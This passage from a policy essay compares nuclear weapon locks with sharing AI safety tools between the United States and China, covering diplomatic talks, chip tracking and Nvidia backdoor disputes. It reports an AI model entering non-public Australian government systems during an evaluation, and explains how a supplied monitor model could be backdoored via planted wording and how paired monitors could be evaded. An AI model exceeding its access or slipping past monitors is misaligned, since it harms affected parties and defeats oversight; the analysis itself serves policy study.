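By 2025 the lock appeared in this literature mainly as a precedent for helping a rival, and less as a design to copy. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States shared "basic designs" for PALs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. RAND wrote in a January 2025 commentary that the United States "shared technology". Both descriptions go further than the record, which consists of a public speech and some conversations between scientists. This matters for AI policy because a state needs far more trust to install a rival's device than to listen to its speech.

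RAND's commentary also shows how much opinion had changed since 2021. RAND published it while Matheny was running the organization, yet it describes avoiding technical cooperation with China as the safer course.

### The case for handing over working tools

An accident with one country's AI system can harm people in another, which gives each government a selfish reason to want its rival's systems under control. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach a foreign computer at once, while a missile has to cross a border to do damage abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients'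 records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing might well have taken it for an attack.

Sharing a working tool can reduce such risks sooner than sharing a description of it. Suppose an American laboratory has a program that spots an agent trying to leave its test environment. Engineers elsewhere could build their own from a description, but they would have to repeat much of the testing and tuning while their agents were running. Jeffrey Ding's argument about tacit knowledge also supports this, since a finished tool contains some of the know-how that a description leaves out.

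Secrecy may also achieve little. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, so withholding one may only delay them. It still values a lead of a few months, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. That is a reasonable case for withholding a technique that makes models more capable, but delaying one that only prevents accidents exposes everyone, including the country that kept the secret, to months of avoidable risk.

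Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a leading state might, for example, share a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. Their conditions are that the technique reduces risk overall and reveals no sensitive commercial or national security information, and few techniques will clearly meet both.

The nuclear record supports the motive for sharing safety tools more than it supports transferring them. Kennedy's officials and Harold Agnew wanted other countries' weapons locked for much the same reason that people now propose sharing AI safety tools with rival states, but no American locking device is known to have gone into a foreign warhead.

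Advocates of sharing usually ask whether the supplier can safely give a tool away and pay less attention to whether the recipient would trust it enough to use it. Bucknall and colleagues come closer than most to addressing the recipient's concern. They warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in infrastructure that the two sides develop together, and they treat this as a risk to any state that cooperates with a rival. A state that receives a finished tool is in a weaker position than a joint developer because it did not see the tool being built.

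They also describe the Open Skies Treaty, which dealt with this kind of suspicion, though they cite it for another purpose. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, at resolutions fixed in advance. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Pakistan's SPD would have understood the reasons for both rules. The safeguards could not prevent political disputes, however, and the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. They also depended on inspectors being able to tell what a camera can see. Inspecting a large AI model is harder, because nobody can work out its behaviour just by examining its parts.

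### The case for sharing concepts, protocols and incident reports

RAND's commentary favours a narrower exchange because many AI safety techniques also make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it to be honest, to be useful or to repeat a government's ideology. A test of how well a model can hack computers could help someone train a model to hack them. Research into the inner workings of models, which aims to show whether a system is safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. These designs help developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese firms are under American export controls.

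Some AI safety techniques also improve the system they are meant to restrain, so a supplier has more to lose by sharing them than by sharing a PAL, which adds nothing to a weapon's explosive force.

The commentary therefore recommends starting with governance. The two countries could compare their frameworks for managing risk and their "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular safeguards if its model reaches a particular ability. They could also discuss "red lines" (levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that would call for a stronger response) and exchange lessons from setting up safety institutes. None of this requires anyone to share code or explain how to train a better model.

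The exchange could run in both directions. According to a RAND commentary, the United States clearly leads in technical safety but could learn from China's rules. All three Chinese regulations on AI systems in force when the commentary appeared required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it. A two-way exchange would be an advantage over the Pakistani programme, in which the Americans had little to learn.

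Bucknall and colleagues reach a partly similar conclusion by different reasoning. They look for research that does little to advance dangerous capabilities, gives away little sensitive information and offers a partner few opportunities to do harm. They consider shared protocols and verification mechanisms particularly suitable. Verification mechanisms let one state check another's claims about its AI systems. Because verification is technical work, they are willing to go further than RAND. Their Cold War example is the Joint Verification Experiment, the American and Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988.

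The nuclear record supports this position better than either of its rivals, because the help that other nuclear states accepted with their warheads was advice. RAND blames the failures with China and Pakistan on a lack of earlier contact between specialists, and doesn't mention that Pakistani officers distrusted American devices. Because a written risk framework cannot contain a kill switch, RAND's preference for governance topics happens to avoid most of that distrust.

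Incident reports would still raise Pakistan's other worry, about revealing secrets. To warn a rival that a model has escaped its controls, a government may have to reveal what the model can do, which safeguards failed and perhaps which networks it entered. Former American officials, trying to persuade sceptics in Washington, have given China a further reason for caution. They argued in July 2026 that safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities", according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

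Protocols also have a practical weakness, because two governments can agree that developers should test a model before releasing it and still have no test that works. Pakistan's coded controls may have a similar weakness if Lewis is right that they lack tamper resistance.

### The case for sharing little

The most cautious position is that sharing safety tools could lead a rival to use AI more widely. Commanders will not put an AI system in charge of anything important while it behaves unpredictably, so a technique that makes it dependable also makes it more attractive for weapons, intelligence and planning. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage driving "faster and more dangerously". The wider use could strengthen the rival's armed forces, or put systems that are only slightly safer where a fault could start a crisis.

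Sharing a safety tool could backfire if it leads a rival to deploy more AI systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival's army runs ten AI systems in sensitive posts, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year. A shared tool halves the risk for each system to 1%, but the army now trusts the systems enough to run 30 of them, so the expected number rises to 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. When a tool halves the risk per system, expected failures increase if the number of systems more than doubles. The supplier is then worse off from the failures alone, and it also faces a stronger opponent.

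The objection that safety tools could lead a rival to deploy AI sooner resembles the old fear that locks would bring Pakistani weapons out of their bunkers sooner. RAND cites that fear as a reason American officials did not share PALs with Pakistan. The reply is that Pakistan would probably have scattered its weapons in a war anyway. Similarly, competition with the United States may push China to deploy AI systems before they are reliable, in which case a safety tool would make each system safer without much changing how many are deployed. The objection is strongest where an army is holding back mainly because it doubts the systems' reliability.

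Fear of theft strengthens the case against sharing. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the outputs of leading American models and use them to train their own, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". An American official who believes the accusation will expect Chinese engineers to study any shared safety tool for what it reveals about the models behind it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the same month that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Anyone who agrees will see even a small contribution to Chinese capability as a serious drawback.

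*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concludes that including an adversary in a proposed American-led project to develop advanced AI with allies would carry an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft. That judgement concerns membership of a project that builds the most powerful models, so it has much less bearing on sharing a single test or monitor. Because excluded rivals might feel threatened, the paper suggests that the project could reassure them that there were no secret training runs, share information with them and even serve as a site for inspections.

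Opponents of sharing these tools can cite the Clinton administration's refusal to share PALs with China and Pakistan's record of passing on a bomb design. They think carefully about the supplier's suspicion of the recipient but hardly consider the recipient's suspicion of the supplier. The recipient's suspicion supports their case in one way, because a supplier loses nothing by withholding a tool that the recipient would refuse.

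If the United States had shared nothing, though, both countries would have missed the benefits of the help that Pakistan did accept. Refusing to share can also increase distrust. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem in the AI competition.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official contacts have so far followed the middle course. American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at their 2023 summit, and the two governments held a dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. That November the presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side accepted a limit on its own behaviour without having to let the other's equipment or experts near its forces.

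Contacts resumed under President Trump, who discussed a new dialogue with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. In early September the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes his hope of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The negotiators kept American chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

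Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, but used the term "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements. In an official response soon afterwards, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

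Bessent was more specific in New York on 10 November, when he said he hoped the two countries would exchange norms for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He also expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. EconoTimes found that China's public summary did not list these subjects, so they may be only on the American agenda. The proposal to exchange testing norms is the closest either government has publicly come to sharing an AI assurance tool, but such norms describe good practice and are not programs that one country would run on the other's models.

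Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. George Chen thought that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. Both can be right, because they are talking about different things. A false or incomplete warning wastes some of the recipient's time, and the recipient can check it against other evidence, whereas a tool with a backdoor may compromise the systems it was supposed to protect.

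By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff even this modest channel, what kind of incident would require a warning or what the other side should do after receiving one. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's concern, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, adds that the arrangement leaves out the companies. This is a serious omission because they run the models and will usually know about an incident first.

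Unofficial contacts are older than official ones and probably more durable. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of talks between American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. Nuclear security shows the risk of relying on official programmes alone. The United States and China jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its Chinese partners now bring specialists together there only unofficially.

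Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests that the two governments could begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to get in the way.

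## Which AI assurance tools would meet the same suspicion

How much distrust hinders sharing depends on what one government offers the other. AI assurance tools range from checklists to chips, and Pakistan's officers would not have objected to a checklist. They feared that American help could be used to disable or locate their weapons, or could reveal secrets about them. These fears were strongest for devices built deep into a weapon and weakest for ideas that their own engineers could apply.

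The table applies the same questions to six kinds of tool. It assumes the recipient distrusts the supplier and takes ordinary precautions, such as running supplied software on computers with no outside connection.

| Tool | How deeply is it built in? | Can the recipient rebuild it from a description? | Could it disable something? | Could it reveal a location? | What does using it disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
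| Written procedures | Not at all | Yes, the text is the tool | No | No | Nothing, unless the supplier wants proof of compliance |
| Published test methods | Not at all | Yes, though a first attempt may be poor | No | No | Nothing, if the results stay at home |
| Open-source test software | Runs beside the AI system | Yes, by reading or rewriting the code | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Nothing, if the results stay at home |
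| Monitor that can halt a weapon's software | Inside the weapon | The principle yes, the tuning hardly | Yes, that is its job | Only if it can transmit | How the weapon's software behaves |
| Trained AI model used as a monitor | Reads what the monitored system does | Only by training another model | Yes, through false alarms | Only if it can send messages out | Samples of the system's behaviour, if the supplier does the tuning |
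| Chip with location or usage checks | In the chip or its basic software | No | Yes, if the chip needs approval to run | Yes, by design | Roughly where the chips are, and perhaps how hard they work |

### Procedures, test methods and open code

A written procedure might set out who may connect an AI agent to a military network, how long a new model must first run in isolation, and who approves its release. The recipient can translate the procedure, remove the parts it dislikes, and use it without installing anything from the supplier. The United States and China already have such documents. RAND mentions the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a counterpart from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The closest Pakistani precedent is staff screening, which the SPD adapted from an American model. Problems arise only if the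 supplier wants to check whether anyone follows the procedure. If it isn't allowed to ask, it will learn as little about what happens to the procedure as the Americans learned about their detectors.

A test method takes a little more work to reuse. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI agent will try to leave the isolated computer it runs on. Engineers deliberately leave a gap in the isolation, give the agent an unrelated task that would be easier if it used the gap, and count how often it does so over several hundred runs. Engineers elsewhere could rebuild the test from this description. They would do better to write their own tasks than to copy the supplier's exact ones, because a model that has met those tasks in training may pass only because it was trained on them.

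The results of a test are more sensitive than the method. A test of how well a model breaks into computers measures a country's offensive ability as well as the danger, and a government that keeps its number of warheads secret is unlikely to publish that score. A supplier could also promote a method with a blind spot it knows about, much as Crypto AG sold ciphers with a mathematical weakness. That deception would be harder to sustain with a public method, which rival laboratories can criticise, than with a machine that only a few customers examined.

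Recipients of open-source software do not have to build most of it. Their engineers can read the code, compile it themselves (turn it into the form a computer runs) and use it on an isolated machine. AI tools have a large advantage over locks here, because a buyer of locks must ruin some of them to learn whether a few differ from the rest. The recipient of a program can confirm in seconds that two copies are identical, and can study a copy without destroying it. All the copies could still share a flaw in the design.

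Reading the code reduces that danger but does not remove it, because a large program draws on other people's components and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary mistake. A very suspicious government could write its own version, run both on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. This would be slow, because many disagreements would be honest errors, often the government's own, but it would leave the government with a tool its engineers understand.

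A lock can stay in a warhead for years, but a program for testing AI models goes out of date as the models change, so the supplier will keep sending new versions. A government that inspects the first version line by line but installs later ones on trust gains very little from the inspection.

### Monitors that can stop a weapon

The closest AI equivalent of a PAL is a separate monitor on a drone whose software plans the route and proposes targets. The monitor compares each command with limits that the crew set before take-off, such as the area in which the drone may fly and a ban on firing after it loses contact, and halts the software if a command breaks a limit. The Pakistani objections to PALs apply almost unchanged. The monitor can stop a shot after the decision to fire, and if it also halted the drone in circumstances that its owner did not know about, it would be a kill switch.

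The owner would find such a monitor harder to judge than a lock, which only compares one number with another. A monitor has to assess behaviour, sometimes wrongly, so its owner expects a few unexplained halts and might not notice sabotage among them. Suppose the drones fly 3,000 test hours without a wrong halt. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of this would be about 5%, so the owner can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this applies only to the test conditions, so the owner could not rule out a halt that depends on an enemy's radar or a particular stretch of border.

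The supplier would also need to know what the drone's normal commands look like, how quickly it must react, and whether it lands, circles or falls when its software stops. Pakistan balked at giving Americans even broad details of its warheads for a similar purpose. The recipient could build the monitor itself, since the principle of using a simple program to check a complicated one is easy to explain, but choosing good limits takes long experience of flights and accidents. A foreign engineer might therefore help most by explaining which limits had failed and why, which doesn't require sharing a device.

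Suspicion also depends on where a tool is placed. Russia built its own TOBOS monitor and kept it on the outside of the warhead container. A drone monitor could likewise run at the ground station and warn the crew without being able to intervene, although the warning might come too late.

### Trained models as monitors

Fixed limits work poorly for an AI agent that writes code and reads documents, because no short list of rules covers everything it might do wrong. Developers can use a second AI model to read the agent's work and flag suspicious steps. If a foreign government supplies that model, the recipient gets a file that typically contains billions of numbers. The recipient can copy the file, inspect every number and run the model on isolated computers, so the model cannot simply send data back to its supplier. But the recipient cannot work out from the numbers how the model will respond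 to every input.

A saboteur would have struggled to get a signal to a warhead lock, but could reach a monitor through its ordinary work. The monitor reads what the agent reads and writes, which may include web pages and messages from strangers. A supplier that had trained it to respond to a particular wording would only need to put that wording where the agent would come across it. The monitor might then raise false alarms that stop the agent, or stay silent while the agent did something harmful, much as a master code opens a lock. Anyone else who discovered the wording could exploit it too.

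*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) show that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, a skilled trainer can hide some backdoors so well that no efficient test would find them. Neither paper shows that anyone has done this to a real product, or that cruder backdoors would survive testing.

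Practical tests can still catch cruder backdoors, but a distrustful government gets less from them than an ordinary customer does. As an invented example, suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplied model contains a backdoor, and it has a test that catches 80% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers its estimate to about 2%. If the supplier had prepared for the test, so that the test caught only 20% of backdoors, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 8%. Published detection methods are therefore more useful against criminals and careless suppliers than against a state whose experts have read the same papers.

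Chinese laboratories train large models, so China could build its own monitor once it knew what the monitor should look for. A government without such laboratories would have to rely on someone else's finished model. That would leave it worse off than Pakistan, whose engineers could make a coded switch.

### What China asked Nvidia

In 2025, China publicly raised two of the fears Pakistan had, this time about a commercial chip. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia, the leading American designer of them, made the H20 to comply with the limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 but reversed course in July, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the change in Beijing. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company over fears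 that outsiders could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely, as Tang reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

The regulator's notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives in English, cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking built into exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, which does not show that the H20 contained it. The regulator asserted that serious security problems had come to light, but it described no fault found in an H20.

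The American proposals were real, and the earliest went further than tracking. In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had trained as a physicist and designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting up. A chip that will not start without a valid licence has something very like a PAL, with Americans holding the code. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other lawmakers introduced ten days later, focused on location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In July the White House's AI Action Plan told officials to explore using "new and existing location verification features". A Chinese official could easily have read "existing" to mean that the chips already had such features.

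China had other reasons to summon Nvidia. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. In 2023 the same internet regulator had failed Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in a security review, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to drop its products. American officials had also publicly belittled the H20 as a fourth-rate export that would keep Chinese buyers away from Huawei, and Chinese commentators had noticed. The summons is therefore weak evidence that the chip has a backdoor and mixed evidence that China fears one, because talk of backdoors also helps a government promote its own chipmakers.

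Nvidia's longer reply in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, which the NSA promoted from 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip, and Nvidia argues that any built-in access would likewise help hackers. It distinguishes such hardware from optional software that the customer controls.

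Within days, Reuters reported that American authorities had been hiding trackers in some shipments of AI servers (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, republished by Nation Thailand, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server trade knew of it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging, and some inside the servers. The authorities used trackers on selected shipments that they suspected were going to China illegally, so the practice has little relevance to lawful sales of the H20.

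More importantly, the trackers show that a manufacturer's honest denial does not rule out tampering by someone else. Nvidia said that it did not install secret tracking devices, and Dell said it was unaware of any government effort to put them in its shipments. Both statements could be true even if a buyer found a tracker inside a server. The makers of an American lock for Pakistan could likewise have sincerely denied tampering they knew nothing about.

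### How a chip can show where it is

Supporters of the location bill mostly favour locating chips by timing signals sent to them, since satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that operators would set up "landmark" servers at known places around the world. A landmark sends the chip a signal and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

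Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, and receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, the signal could have travelled at most 600 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit grows to 6,000 kilometres, which includes most of China, but the chip may still be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to send an inspector.

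Chip location verification discloses much less than a hidden beacon would. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method as giving no exact location and keeping the data on the chip private. Critics who compare it with the Clipper Chip, which exposed the content of messages, overstate the resemblance. Still, regular signals would show how many chips an organisation has switched on, and several landmarks together would narrow down their location. Usage checks, such as a record of how long chips had worked together, would also reveal the size of the owner's AI projects.

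Unlike a warhead in a bunker, most AI chips work in data centres with network connections. An army that kept its chips off outside networks could not respond to location checks. If the rules treated a missing response as grounds for inspection, the army would face awkward questions. If the rules required a response before a chip would run, the location check would become a kill switch that disabled offline chips by default.

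The method also has a weakness, because the chip proves its identity with a secret key. A smuggler with physical access to the chip might extract the key and use it to answer from a different machine in the right country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead, and they recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This would move the check deeper into the hardware, as happened with nuclear locks over time, and a foreign buyer would be no happier with a more deeply embedded check.

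CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a research centre at Georgetown University in September 2026, concludes that signal-based checks backed by physical inspections are the best available option. They would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial price. The paper also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### From an option to a requirement

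In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The industry still opposed compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill that month. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a security mechanism broadly enough to include software, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move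 the chips back in time.

The two governments meanwhile argued over a more powerful chip, the H200. An American commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By then Chinese chipmakers had taken over much of the market. Like Pakistan, China was choosing which American equipment to accept, although it also had a domestic industry to protect.

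In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do what the bill asked. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview, which he gave to *MIT Technology Review*, and notes that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. The admission may be less significant than it sounds, because the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

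Foster also said he would propose a stricter law in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to prove it had one before connecting. This revives the plan he described in May 2025. Ukraine's experience with Russian-controlled locks shows why a foreign owner would object even if nothing were hidden, since whoever issues the licences can stop renewing them.

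On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, meaning newer companies that rent out AI chips. The tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, would let them verify the identity and location of their products for American export audits. In August 2025 Nvidia had defended optional software under the customer's control as the opposite of a backdoor. Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor in the sense of a hidden function, since Nvidia announced the change openly. But any buyer who had worried that a voluntary feature might become compulsory was right.

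By mid-November the Chip Security Act was part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December.

A PAL on a Pakistani warhead would have served Pakistan too, whereas location checks on chips exist to keep them away from China, among others. A Chinese buyer gains nothing from these checks except perhaps permission to buy. The H20 dispute is therefore a harsher test of trust than an offer of safety tools would be, and China might react more calmly to a monitor that protected Chinese systems.

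### Design choices and their costs

A supplier that wants a suspicious government to use its tool does best to send a description from which the government can build its own version, and examples to check that version against. For a test of whether AI agents try to escape, the examples might be records of agents that did and did not try, each with the correct verdict. This avoids most of the fear about hidden functions. The drawbacks are delay and lower quality, because the recipient will repeat mistakes that the supplier made years ago, and its version may lack the features that are hardest to reproduce, as Pakistan's coded controls probably do.

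If a description of the tool is not enough, the supplier can publish the source code, keep the program small enough for a few engineers to read, and let the recipient decide when to install updates. Publishing the code also helps people who want unsafe models to pass the test. A recipient that delays every update until it has read the changes will use the tool for months with faults that the supplier has already fixed.

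For any tool attached to a weapon, the recipient's own engineers should write the part that can halt the weapon, and the supplier should provide only advice or warnings. But the supplier then cannot know whether the recipient set sensible limits. A warning that cannot stop the weapon is also weaker protection against software that acts faster than people do.

A government that cannot train its own monitoring model could use two models from suppliers that are unlikely to work together, and treat an action as suspicious if either model flags it. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. Someone trying to get a harmful action past them would have to compromise both. But if each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, the pair will flag nearly 10%, and either supplier could still cause trouble with false alarms. Two models trained on similar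 material will also tend to miss the same things, so together they will miss more than 1% of harmful actions.

Chips offer the least room for such compromises, because the buyer can neither rebuild the check nor do without it. The most helpful step would be to let a chip that fails to report keep working while prompting an inspection. That would relieve the fear of a remote shutdown, but a smuggler could disconnect the chip and use it until an inspector found it. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation operate the servers, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, but a buyer in Beijing would regard that organisation as American. An operator that both governments accepted would be easier to trust, but they would first have to agree on who it was and what it could tell Washington.
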